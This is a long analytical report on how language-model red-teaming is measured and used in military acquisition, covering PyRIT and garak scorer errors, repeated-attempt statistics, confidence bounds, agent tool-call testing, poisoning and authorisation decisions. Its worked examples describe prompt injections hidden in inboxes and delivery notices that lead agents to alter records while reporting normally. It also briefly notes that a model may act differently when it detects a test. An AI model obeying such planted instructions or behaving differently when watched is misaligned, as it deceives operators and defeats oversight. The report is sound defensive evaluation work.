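In *When Scanners Lie*, Fujitsu researchers Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of scorer matters. They ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models and scored the replies twice, first with garak's default scorers, which mostly look for fixed words or patterns, and then with the language model Grok 4.1. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of the replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six.

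For those 22 categories, the researchers compared both sets of scores with labels from another model, GPT-5.2. Grok's labels matched GPT-5.2's on 89% of the replies, and those from garak's own scorers matched on 72%. On requests for malware, garak's default scorer matched only 21% of the time. But garak's scorers did better than Grok in four categories, so replacing every simple scorer with a model would be a mistake. GPT-5.2's labels could also be wrong. One of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them, which is reassuring, but the sample was small and the researcher had a stake in the result.

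In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion using 6,642 human labels. They attacked four open models with five methods and used four specialised safety scorers to classify the replies. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time, the scorers did little better than guessing. One scorer correctly classified 45% of one model's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% of another's. Combining several scorers didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong answer.

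People had labelled only replies that yet another scorer had flagged, and they considered 22% of these harmful. This sample leaves out the obvious refusals that any scorer gets right, so accuracy over a whole run would be higher. That omission, along with the different attacks and scorers, helps explain the gap between this result and the 89%. But the disputed replies decide the success rate, so a hospital's scorer could be right about nearly all replies and still produce a badly wrong count of failures.

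### What repetition does to the rate

If an attack works 1% of the time, the chance that it works at least once in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The 1% rate is the relevant figure for a doctor who asks once, but it understates the risk from an enemy who can keep trying.

The calculation assumes that every prompt has the same chance of success, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that one prompt in 100 always works and the rest never do. The average is still 1%, but 100 tries of each prompt will break only 1% of them. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) deals with the cases in between by letting the chance vary from prompt to prompt along a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities. With an average of 1% and most prompts close to zero, the share that works within 100 tries might be about 22%.[^]

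According to *The Great Pretender* (2026), researchers have used this approach to predict success within 1,000 tries from the results of only 100. This could save a lot of testing, but the prediction relies on the curve being right for prompts that rarely work, and 100 tries provide very little evidence about those prompts.

Repeated tries can expose failures that a single try misses. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, a small open model from Meta. With one reply per request, the success rate was zero on all three scorers they used. With 100 replies per request, it was 100% on a scorer that looked for refusal phrases, 80% on a trained classifier and 50% on a language model. One of the researchers read the replies and, without formal criteria, put the rate at about 42%, which suggests that the model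 would help with nearly half the requests if someone kept asking.

The success rates range from 42% to 100% because every extra reply is another chance for a false alarm. In the hospital's run, each objective gets 50 replies. Even if the assistant never failed and the scorer's mistakes were independent, a 2% false alarm rate would lead the scorer to flag at least one reply for about 64% of the objectives. The team would then report that about 13 of its 20 objectives had succeeded. Schwinn and colleagues found this effect in an attack that can try up to 10,000 variations of a request. In one comparison, that attack had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after they corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

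### What a run without failures supports

Suppose clinicians review the flags and find no real failures in 1,000 independent prompts. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the team can report 0.3% as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. When there are no failures, this bound is roughly three divided by the number of prompts.

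In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that a run with no failures is useful evidence, but how useful depends on how rare the failure is. By Kaur's method, a clean run of 1,000 prompts is about 150 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only about 1.6 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps to tell those rates apart. If one reply in 10,000 is a failure, the team would need about 30,000 independent prompts to keep the chance of a clean run below 5%.

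The hospital's prompts are not independent, because the 50 prompts for each objective share a goal and a seed prompt. An assistant that handles one well will probably handle the others well. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in a group and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With 50 prompts per objective and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 10.8. The 1,000 prompts therefore give about as much information as 93 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 3%.

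Kaur calls this a rough shortcut and recommends a beta-binomial model, which represents the differences between groups directly. With the same correlation, that model gives a bound of about 1.4%. If all 50 prompts for an objective succeeded or failed together, the run would amount to 20 trials and the bound would be about 14%. Adding objectives would therefore help the hospital much more than adding rewordings.

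Researchers often ignore this problem. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for analysing test results, cites work in which the correct margin of error was more than three times the usual one. Kaur counts a whole adaptive attack as one trial because each prompt depends on earlier replies, so a ten-turn PyRIT conversation counts as one trial. Repeating the whole run is also a useful check. In *ACEA* (2026), three runs of the same attack against the same system had success rates of 20%, zero and 20%, so a team that had made only the second run would have reported that every attack failed.

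A clean result also depends on the scorer. A scorer with a 2% false alarm rate should produce about 20 flags even if the assistant is flawless, so a run with no flags would suggest that something was wrong with the scorer. Clinicians can dismiss the false alarms, but they don't see the failures the scorer missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a scorer for customer-service-style agents that recognised only about a fifth of the known types of failure. The hospital can't set a bound without checking what share of real failures its own scorer catches. If it caught only a fifth, the 0.3% bound would become 1.5%.

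Kaur suggests using a positive control, a system known to be faulty. The hospital could build a copy of its assistant that omits one allergy in ten and test it in the same run. If the run didn't detect the fault, a clean result for the real assistant would be weak evidence that it has no such fault.

### Why the bound covers only similar attacks

Even a correct bound applies only to prompts like those in the run. Suppose the assistant drops allergies only from notes longer than ten pages, and every test note fits on one page. It could pass all 1,000 prompts and then fail on every long note in the hospital. Testing more one-page notes would lower the bound, but the assistant would still fail on the long ones.

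Kaur compared two public collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages from chatbot users. On a scale of textual similarity, prompts within the collections scored about 0.18 against each other and about 0.06 against the real messages. This is good evidence that the collections don't represent ordinary use, but it doesn't show that they differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

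For a military, even a good collection of past attacks would have limited value, because an enemy doesn't choose attacks at random. If 999 fail and one works, the enemy will keep using the one that works. The collection also can't include methods invented after the test.

### Can you compare rates from different tools?

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable things and the measurements are valid. The research they examined often did not meet these conditions.

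One study reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. But its attack counted as successful if any of 392 replies was harmful, while the rival got only one reply. With 392 independent tries, an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 and took 50 replies to each at a very high temperature. The success rate was 83%, close to the 88% that another study had reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The two studies used different scorers, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that some sophisticated attacks may gain much of their success from repetition.

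Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number of tries. Against Vicuna, another small open model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request initially succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 32% for one that puts the request in a science-fiction story. The rewriting attack had up to 25 replies and the story attack only one. When both had up to five, the story attack succeeded 66% of the time and the rewriting attack 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

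Using the same scorer on two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems fail half the time and the scorer is 80% accurate on each, yet it could report failure rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if the scorer catches 76% of real failures with a 16% false alarm rate on the first system, but catches 90% with a 30% false alarm rate on the second. A buyer relying on these scores would choose the first system, even though both fail equally often.

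Changing the scorer can have an even larger effect. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96% when replies were checked for refusal phrases and 2.7% when a language model scored them. Many of the replies had only translated the request back into English. The experiment used three small models and 50 requests, and nobody independently checked the accuracy of the language model's scoring, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

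The prompts may be poor tests. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one set of supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. A model that answers this question has a higher attack success rate but is no more dangerous.

Success rates from tools such as PyRIT and garak can also differ because the tools work differently. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) found that four popular tools varied in their attacks, scorers and reports, and that PyRIT had no formal report format at the time. A model's grade in garak depends on a group of reference models that garak's developers update, so the grade can change when the model hasn't. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) reports that less visible settings also affect results, including the format that marks each speaker's turn and the rounding of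 a model's weights to save memory.

A military that wants to compare two systems should therefore run the same prompts on both, with the same number of tries, and measure the scorer's errors separately for each. It also needs enough prompts to detect a difference. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 independent prompts per system. The hospital's 1,000 would probably be too few to show that an update had halved the number of dangerous summaries.

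### What a usable report must state

Public reports rarely include enough detail for any of these calculations. Kaur reviewed nine documents from AI companies and found only one result with exact numbers for both failures and trials. It came from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts drew at least one reply that was worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five replies per prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 replies were bad, so readers can't work out how often a user would see one. The Pentagon reported 800 medical findings but not the number of trials.

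Drawing on the recommendations of Kaur, Nguyen and colleagues, and Chouldechova and colleagues, a report on the hospital's run would need at least the following:

| Item | What the hospital's report should state |
|---|---|
| Objectives | All 20, the harm each represents, and why the team chose them |
| Attempts | Ten rewordings per objective, five tries of each, one turn per conversation, and any rule for stopping early |
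| Results | 30 flagged replies and the number that clinicians confirmed, for each objective as well as in total |
| Scorer error | The scorer's model, instructions and settings, the share of real failures it caught, its false alarm rate, and how many replies people checked |
| Uncertainty | A range for the true failure rate that allows for prompts with a shared objective |
| Model version | The exact version of the model and of the software around it, with the test date |
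| Settings | The assistant's instructions, temperature, filters and access to other systems |
| Gaps | Kinds of input and attack that the team did not try, such as long notes |

The team should also keep PyRIT's record of the run. If the scorer later proves unreliable, the team can rescore the saved replies without repeating the attacks.

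## Which automated tools do armed forces use, and what do they miss?

No public contract, official document or research paper appears to show that American or British forces use PyRIT. The US Army has described its own tool, ARGUS, and in March 2026 the Pentagon asked companies for a larger system that would include automated attacks. Such tools mainly send prompts and evaluate the replies, so they can miss failures such as a drone mistaking a decoy for a tank or an analyst believing a wrong answer.

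The lack of evidence that armed forces use PyRIT doesn't mean much, because the tool is free and a military team can download it without signing a contract. Rubinlake puts downloads at about 80,000 in the 30 days to 30 September 2026, though many probably came from automated systems that reinstall the software each time they run. *PyRIT* lists a connection to Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, so a team could use the tool on a network cut off from the internet. PyRIT's licence lets anyone build the code into another product.

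### ARGUS, the Army's own tool

According to the U.S. Army, the Army Responsible-AI Guardrail Utility System (ARGUS) runs over 1,000 tests on a language model before deployment, checking for weaknesses such as prompt injection, bias and harmful content. In "enforce mode", it can also block malicious prompts and outputs. Foteini Argiropoulos, a computer scientist who supports the Army software centre behind ARGUS, presented it on 2 June 2026 at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland.

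Testers attack a model on purpose so that developers can repair the weaknesses they find, while a filter judges messages during use and leaves the model unchanged. If 50 of 1,000 attacks work on a model and a filter stops 40 of them, the filtered system fails only ten times, but an enemy who learns to get past the filter can still use all 50. An official deciding whether to use the system would need the number of failures both with and without the filter.

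Filters also block honest users. If soldiers send 10,000 harmless prompts a day and the filter wrongly stops 1% of them, 100 requests fail each day. These errors are harder to avoid in an army than in an office, because soldiers have good reasons to ask about explosives and poisons. A medic asking how a nerve agent stops someone breathing will use many of the same words as a poisoner.

Using the same rules to score tests and filter messages would also be a mistake. Any harmful reply that the rules missed would pass the filter and then be scored as safe, so the filter would appear to work perfectly. The Army has not said whether ARGUS uses separate rules for the two.

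The Army doesn't appear to have published any results from ARGUS, such as which models it tested, how many attacks worked or whether a finding delayed a deployment. The figure of 1,000 tests could mean 1,000 different attacks or 20 attacks with 50 wordings each. The Army's statement that enforce mode ensures "secure and reliable" systems is a strong claim for any filter, and it seems to have no published evidence behind it.

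### The Pentagon's request for an evaluation harness

An evaluation harness is software that runs the same tests on many AI systems and reports the results in a common format. On 11 March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and the office that oversees US intelligence agencies asked companies for one in a project called MYSTIC DEPOT. Companies had until 24 March to respond.

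DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) quotes much of the request, which requires the harness to work on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on air-gapped computers (those with no outside connection). It should take in new models and test them automatically. The government also wants benchmarks for its own kinds of work, with protection against gaming, such as a vendor training a model on the test questions. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) adds that the harness must not favour any vendor and must define a good score in terms that decision-makers can act on.

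Automated red teaming, "including the execution of adversarial prompts and attack patterns", is only one part of the request. The harness must also simulate failing networks and compare how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together perform.

Earlier, CDAO officials had also planned to automate as much of their generative AI testing as possible, according to DefenseScoop. They wanted to eventually get an alert whenever a model began to stray from the subjects they had tested it on.

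There seems to be no public record of a contract for MYSTIC DEPOT or of a working harness. If the Pentagon gets a shared harness, results from different programmes would be easier to compare. But a bad scorer would distort the results of every programme that used it, and an enemy who obtained the list of attacks would learn what all of them had prepared for.

### Tools and permissions of AI agents

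Suppose an AI agent helps a logistics officer by reading messages, checking stocks and changing delivery orders. An enemy sends the officer a message with a hidden instruction to redirect fuel to the wrong depot. The agent changes the order and gives the officer a normal summary of the day's messages. A scorer that checks only the summary would count the attack as a failure.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, concluded in a June 2026 evaluation that PyRIT was good at sending prompts in bulk, holding hostile conversations and recording replies. But PyRIT assessed agents by what they wrote, without observing which tools they used or what they stored in memory. The evaluation rates PyRIT's support for prompt-level tests of agents at 80% and for system-level tests at 40%, but does not explain how it calculated these figures, so they are best read as rough opinions.

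A text scorer can be wrong in both directions:

| | The agent did not use the tool | The agent used the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **The reply refuses** | A real refusal | A real failure that the scorer misses |
| **The reply agrees** | A false alarm, since nothing happened | A real failure that the scorer catches |

In a follow-up article, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends recording the agent's actual tool calls and comparing them with its replies.

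Memory causes a similar problem. Some agents keep notes between conversations, so an enemy could plant a false note that affects a decision days later. The Alliance's sample attacks don't test this, because they put nothing into an agent's stored memory. They only test whether the model accepts a false claim that it received some permission earlier, such as to delete system logs.

The sample tests are also small, with 20 prompts each. The evaluation includes results for them, with no successful attacks in one set, but these seem to be illustrations because the plan later includes instructions to run the tests. Even if the results were real, zero successes in 20 independent prompts would only support an upper bound of about 14% on the attack success rate, which is too high to confirm the rate below 5% that the Alliance expects from a well-guarded model.

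Some of the evaluation's criticisms no longer apply to the current release of PyRIT. The Alliance published the evaluation five weeks before version 1.0.0, and its examples use old names for PyRIT's parts. It describes PyRIT's built-in connections as largely limited to OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure and general web links, but version 1.2.1 also connects to Anthropic, Google, Amazon and others, and can operate a web browser. PyRIT also now has named techniques and ready-made scenarios, which address the complaint that it has no official library of attacks.

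PyRIT can use more than one target in a single test. The prompt injection test in Microsoft's *Cross-domain Prompt Injection (XPIA) Workflow* targets both a storage account and an assistant, but it does not test several agents working together. A variant in Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.workflow* pauses while a tester starts the assistant by hand and pastes its output back in. This could be useful on an isolated military network, but the scorer would again receive only text.

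The main criticism is better supported, because Microsoft's description of PyRIT 1.2.1 covers tests of complete applications but doesn't mention recording an agent's tool calls. A programmer could add this feature, and RAMPART, a separate tool Microsoft built on PyRIT, has it. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) presents RAMPART as a tool for engineers who are still building an agent, whereas PyRIT mainly serves security researchers who attack finished systems from outside.

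Microsoft's *XPIA*, part of RAMPART's documentation, explains how such a test works. RAMPART hides an instruction where the agent will read it, such as in an inbox, then sends an ordinary request that makes the agent look there. It then checks whether the agent took the forbidden action, such as emailing the attacker, and removes the planted text. If RAMPART has access only to the agent's replies and has recorded no tool calls, it changes a verdict of "safe" to "undetermined". A military team should likewise treat a clean PyRIT run against an agent as undetermined.

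Even a complete record of tool calls doesn't show which permissions an agent should have. If a logistics agent never needs to redirect fuel, the safest fix is to remove its ability to do so. A person can find this unneeded permission by reading the agent's list of permissions, without sending any prompts.

### Poisoned training data

Suppose an army trains a model to pick out urgent messages from public channels that an enemy also uses. For months, the enemy posts trivial messages containing an odd phrase. Analysts correctly label these as unimportant, and the model learns to associate the phrase with unimportant messages. Later, the enemy adds the phrase to real orders so that the model will overlook them.

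A tester could find this weakness with prompts only by including the phrase. If the phrase were three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be a trillion possibilities. PyRIT took about 42 minutes to send 1,000 prompts in the hospital example, and at that speed it would need about 80,000 years to try them all. A clever search could be much faster, but inspecting the training data is a better place to start.

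DoD (2025), the US Defense Department's guide to cybersecurity risk in AI, tells organisations to protect training data as well as inputs and outputs, and warns that a model may otherwise learn to make "misinformed choices". It adds that an AI system may keep changing in service as its owners update the training data. A team would therefore have to check each new batch, because a single inspection before deployment would miss anything the enemy posted later.

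This is harder with a commercial model, whose training data the buyer usually can't inspect. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, argues that commercial models are a much greater security threat than those built for military purposes. Her claim is plausible with regard to training data, but a military that builds its language model by adapting a commercial or open one will inherit whatever was in the original data.

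### Altered model weights

Someone could also change a model after it has passed its tests. At a repair depot, for example, an enemy agent might replace the model on a reconnaissance drone with a copy that ignores one type of missile launcher. The earlier tests would not reveal the swap because they were run on the original model.

The usual protection is to compare the digital fingerprints of the tested file and the file on the drone. A match shows that the files are identical, but not that the tested file was clean. The military can't make this comparison itself if a company runs the model on its own servers and sends back only the replies.

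At the June forum, the U.S. Army presented another tool, Dyadikos, which uses machine learning to look for malicious code in compiled programs. It takes minutes, while a manual review can take weeks. Dyadikos might catch a harmful program delivered with a model, but the model's weights are numbers rather than program instructions, and the Army doesn't mention using the tool to inspect them.

### Sensors and physical deception

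PyRIT's image converter lets it test slightly more than typed prompts, but an enemy on a battlefield changes the scene in front of the camera. If a drone is counting tanks at a river crossing, for example, the enemy might set out inflatable decoys and cover the real tanks with branches. Whether this fools the drone depends on its height, the weather and the light, none of which PyRIT controls.

A team could photograph the decoys and send the pictures to the model as a cheap first test, but it would still need to test outdoors to see whether the deception works on a moving drone, as DARPA plans to do with vehicles in SABER. DARPA's *SABER Proposer Day Presentation* (2025) marks the connection between the sensors and the stored data as one of the weak points. An enemy who controlled that connection could send the model yesterday's images of an empty road, even if the camera was working normally.

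Field trials can test both such failures and the people who have to deal with them. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) distinguishes developmental testing, which checks a system against its contract, from operational testing, which measures whether typical users can accomplish a mission with it in its intended setting. A camera could meet its contract on a clear test range and still not work well enough for soldiers in fog.

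Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes a week-long simulated battle in which the 4th Infantry Division used a new command platform, NGC2, across 1,000 square miles of the Mojave Desert. During recent testing of the platform, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked for tampering. A tool that tests models with prompts, such as PyRIT, can't show whether soldiers can keep fighting after an application is isolated. Even if the alarm is false, losing a working map in the middle of a battle could do as much harm as an attack.

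### Secret data

A team can test a copy of a system with the classified data removed, but then it can't find out which secrets the real system would reveal. If it tests the real system, everyone who reads the results needs clearance, and PyRIT's database becomes classified too. The attacking model and the scorer also have to run on the classified network, because sending the replies to an outside commercial model would leak them. The request for MYSTIC DEPOT to work on air-gapped computers suggests that the Pentagon knows about this problem.

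One compromise is to plant invented secrets, such as a report about a base that doesn't exist. If an agent shows this report to a user without clearance, the system's access controls have failed, and a simple program can detect the leak by searching for the base's name. A prompt tool suits this test because it can try thousands of requests without exposing anything real.

Tests with planted secrets don't detect leaks that arise when the system draws conclusions from several harmless facts. Suppose an assistant can read orders for cold-weather clothing, ferry bookings and a list of cancelled leave. None of these is secret alone, but together they might reveal when and where an operation will start. A scorer could recognise this leak only if it had been given the plan. DoD recommends that system owners periodically examine what a system produces and consider whether it needs a higher level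 of protection. That review would have to include someone who knows the operation.

### Operators who trust wrong answers

A prompt tool records only the model's reply, but the harm often depends on what the reader does next. An intelligence analyst who suspects that an enemy is about to attack might ask a chatbot whether recent troop movements support that view. A model that tends to agree with its user will probably find support for it. An IBTimes UK article on VictorBot, an Army chatbot, discusses this danger and cites a February 2026 paper from Princeton, which found that ordinary chatbot conversations could make people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

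Because of this effect, a more accurate model can be more dangerous. Suppose model A is wrong 2% of the time, but writes so convincingly that analysts catch only one mistake in ten. Model B is wrong 5% of the time, but shows its sources, so analysts catch four mistakes in five. Then 1.8% of A's answers mislead analysts, compared with 1% of B's. PyRIT would score A higher, since it measures only the replies.

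MYSTIC DEPOT's comparison of people working with and without AI could show the difference. The testers should be ordinary analysts under normal time pressure, not volunteers looking for mistakes. The comparison also needs questions with known answers, which are hard to find in intelligence work. Some could come from old cases, as long as the analysts don't know the outcomes and the model's training data doesn't include them.

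### Attacks nobody has written down

PyRIT can combine known techniques in new ways, and its attacking model may occasionally invent a new one. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect PyRIT to benefit as the models it uses improve, so it is likely to rely less on known techniques. But the tester still chooses the objectives, and the Cloud Security Alliance warns that experts have to keep updating the collections of attacks.

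Relying on public libraries of attacks is riskier for a military, because a foreign intelligence service has a reason to keep its best attack secret until a war. Developers can also train their models to resist published attacks, so a good result may show only that the model was trained on them. An agent might resist every known form of prompt injection and still follow an instruction spread across five weather reports. A crowd or a permanent team is more likely to think of such an attack, though neither is certain to.

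Test results are also a weaker guide to real use if a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test.

### Which method can test which risk?

The table gives rough judgements, based on the assumption that a standing team has clearance and access to the real system and a crowd works on an unclassified copy.

| Risk | Prompt tool | Expert crowd | Standing team | Field trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
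| Known jailbreaks and prompt injections | Good, especially for repeated tests | Good, with more variety | Good | Poor, unless testers stage an attack |
| Agents' tools and permissions | Partial, and only with a record of tool calls | Partial | Good | Partial, but shows the effect on the mission |
| Poisoned training data | Poor, unless the trigger is known | Poor | Partial, by inspecting the data | Poor |
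| Altered model weights | Poor | Poor | Good, if it has a fingerprint of a trusted file | Poor |
| Sensors and physical deception | Very limited, using stored images | Partial, mainly for ideas | Good, with an outdoor test site | Good |
| Leaks of secret data | Partial, using planted secrets | Poor | Good for access controls, partial for combined facts | Partial |
| Operators who trust wrong answers | None | Partial, since experts can identify the wrong answers | Partial | Good, if it compares people with and without AI |
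| Attacks nobody has written down | Limited | Best chance of variety | Partial, with help from outsiders | Partial, mostly by accident |

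## How are test findings meant to decide whether a US military system is fielded?

No public rule automatically stops the US military from fielding an AI system that a red team has broken. Someone has to judge how serious the flaw is, developers try to fix it, testers check the fix, and a named official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Several documents describe parts of this process, but only some are binding. The most detailed binding rules for testing AI exclude generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to develop a common way of assessing models by June 2027.

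### Judging one finding

Suppose the Army wants a language-model assistant that reads suppliers' documents and updates the records of spare parts. A red team gives a test copy of the assistant a delivery notice for 40 helicopter filters that have not arrived. The team has hidden an instruction in the notice, in white text on a white page, to record the filters as received and cancel the reminder to check on them. The assistant does both, then gives the supply sergeant a normal summary of the day's deliveries.

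The team repeats the attack 50 times, and it works 12 times. For each attempt, the team saves the document, the versions of the model and the software around it, and every change the assistant made to the stock records.

The seriousness of an attack that succeeds 24% of the time depends on whether the unit checks its records. If a clerk counts every delivery before anyone relies on the records, the unit loses a few minutes, but otherwise it may not discover that it has no filters until a helicopter needs one. The red team knows how the attack works, but it needs a maintenance officer to explain how a missing filter would affect a mission.

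*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), written by the Department of Defense's operational test office, DOT&E, takes a similar approach. Testers must evaluate the consequences of a system's errors and vulnerabilities, and they decide how much to test by assessing the risk to the mission. The manual doesn't cover language models, but the method suits the assistant well. In this example, the reviewers rate the finding high risk because the sergeant sees no sign of the attack and the attacker only needs to send a document.

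### Repair and retest

The developers first add a filter that deletes text a human reader couldn't see. The original attack now fails all 50 times. This shows that the filter stops white text, but an attacker could put the same instruction in small print on page 30 of a parts catalogue. The red team writes 200 new versions of the attack, and six (3%) work.

The developers then remove the assistant's permission to change stock records, so it can only propose changes for the sergeant to approve. The six attacks still produce false proposals, but none alters a record unless the sergeant approves the change. This limits the damage instead of relying on the model to resist every attack, as David C advised for prompt injection in general.

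The fix depends on the sergeant, who may stop reading carefully after approving 200 correct proposals in a row. To test this, the team mixes false proposals into a normal week's work and finds that sergeants catch nine out of ten. If 3% of hostile documents produce a false proposal and sergeants miss a tenth of those, about 0.3% of the attacks succeed, or about three false records for every 1,000 hostile documents.

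The retest also has to include documents that contain no attack. The new filter might delete a hazard warning that a supplier had printed in pale grey, and the approval step might take so long that staff go back to a spreadsheet. Either problem could make the repaired assistant less useful than the vulnerable one.

### Who accepts the remaining risk?

The programme manager now has to list the remaining weakness in a plan of action and milestones, a register of unresolved security problems and the work needed to fix them. According to DoD's guide to cybersecurity risk in AI, organisations must track unmitigated risks there until they close them. They may adapt the usual security measures to suit an AI system, but may not skip steps or accept "unmanageable risks". However, each organisation sets its own risk tolerance, so two of them could disagree about whether the same risk is manageable.

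An authorising official then decides whether the assistant may run. The table shows how the official might reach any of four decisions about it.

| Decision | When it might make sense | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Staff count every delivery anyway, so a false record would last only a few hours | The assistant enters service, and the weakness stays on the register |
| Field with limits | Sergeants usually catch false proposals, and the Army badly needs the time saved | Two depots use the assistant for six months and count their filters weekly |
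| Delay | The developers have a promising repair that nobody has tested | The red team attacks a new test copy that has no access to real records |
| Reject | The assistant saves time only if it can change records without approval | The Army keeps its present method or looks for another product |

In formal military cybersecurity terms, these correspond roughly to an authorisation to operate, an authorisation with conditions, an interim authorisation to test, and a denial.

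Others besides the authorising official can stop a system. For large purchases, a separate official, the milestone decision authority, uses the testers' reports to decide whether the programme moves to its next stage. A commander may also refuse to use a system that both officials have approved. Each may therefore assume that someone else has looked into the filters. The best protection is probably for the red team's report to name the decision that each finding affects and the person who makes it.

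A test finding can become outdated after a system is fielded. If the company behind the model releases an update, an attack that worked 3% of the time might work 10% of the time. For the systems it covers, *DoD Manual 5000.101* requires programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger new testing after a system enters service. It also requires testers to support ways of switching back to an earlier version or a safer mode if something goes wrong.

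This is how the process is meant to work. The military rarely publishes its authorisation decisions or its registers of open weaknesses, so outsiders can't count the findings that have led to a delay or a rejection. The Pentagon's medical pilot is typical in this respect.

### What an authorisation to operate doesn't show

An authorisation to operate (ATO) is a named official's written acceptance of a US government system's remaining risk, which allows the system to run. Katherine Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, calls it the federal government's formal mechanism for assessing and approving software. Military ATOs follow DoD Instruction 8510.01, which CDAO lists as the policy setting out the Risk Management Framework for the department's systems.

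Under that framework, the system's owner first works out how much harm would follow if the system's information were leaked, tampered with or made unavailable. The owner then chooses security measures to match, such as access controls and logs, and an assessor checks them. The authorising official reads the results, decides whether to authorise the system, and is supposed to revisit that decision as the system changes.

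An assistant could do well in this process and still give bad answers. Suppose it recommends the wrong filter in 4% of orders because it confuses two models of helicopter. A security assessment could easily miss this error, since nobody has broken in, leaked anything or tampered with the records. Conversely, an assistant that nearly always picks the right filter might fail to get an ATO because it stores its passwords in an unprotected file.

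DoD's guide does not set expectations for how well an AI system should perform, and refers readers to the CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit for that. But it tells authorising officials to consider test and evaluation results and the system's mission along with the security results, so an official could refuse an authorisation to operate (ATO) because an assistant kept choosing the wrong filter. A buyer shouldn't treat an ATO alone as evidence of accuracy, because it doesn't show whether the official looked at such results.

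Pressure to speed up the process could widen this gap. Carroll reports that people describe the ATO process as slow, duplicative and ineffective. The Pentagon's chief information officer has introduced a new approach to cybersecurity risk, which DoW CIO describes as relying on automation and continuous monitoring, with tests based on real threats. Organisations are also supposed to reuse one another's assessments. ("DoW" stands for Department of War, the name the administration now uses for the Defense Department.)

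Reusing an approval makes sense for the parts of a system that stay the same, such as a data centre's locks, but less sense for prompt injection, where the danger depends on what the model reads and what it can do afterwards. An assessor who approved a model for drafting letters may not have considered hidden instructions in a delivery notice. Before the Army reuses that approval for the spare-parts assistant, someone needs to test the model with the new documents and permissions.

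### Orders and advice

Programme managers have to follow some of the Pentagon's testing documents and may only be encouraged to follow others. According to slides by CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre for cybersecurity, instructions and manuals set out what the department requires, while guidebooks explain how to do it.

| Document | Status | What it contributes | Who acts on it |
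|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO test frameworks, May 2024 | Advice | Separate approaches to testing models, their users, complete systems and operations | Test teams |
| *DoD Manual 5000.101*, December 2024 | Order | Tests with realistic missions and attacks on AI, but not for generative AI | Programme managers and operational testers |
| CDAO generative AI toolkit, December 2024 | Advice | Help with managing the risks of generative AI | Organisations that build or use it |
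| Developmental testing guidebook, February 2025 | Advice | Early testing and requirements that testers can measure | Government test teams |
| AI cybersecurity guide, July 2025 | Mostly advice, but cites binding rules | Security measures and a register of open risks | System owners and authorising officials |

The frameworks announced by CDAO (2024) divide testing into four parts: the model, how people work with the system, how the system's parts fit together, and operational use. For the spare-parts assistant, the team could use the model framework to plan tests of whether the language model follows hidden instructions, and the operational framework to plan a trial in which supply staff try to keep helicopters flying while hostile documents arrive. A model that resists 97% of attacks might do well in the model tests and still fail the operational trial if the remaining 3% leave a squadron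 without parts.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development. It warns that AI models can be unpredictable and sensitive to small changes in their input, which makes it hard to generalise from particular tests. The red team ran into this problem when the filter stopped all 50 original attacks but not all 200 variations.

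The guidebook also urges testers to help write requirements that can be tested in practice. "The assistant shall resist prompt injection" would be a poor requirement, because people could disagree about whether the assistant had met it. A better one would state which kinds of document the attackers may use, how many attempts they get, and which changes to the records count as a failure. But the guidebook leaves the special problems of testing generative AI to future editions, so a team testing the assistant would have to work out much of the detail itself.

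### The binding manual leaves out chatbots

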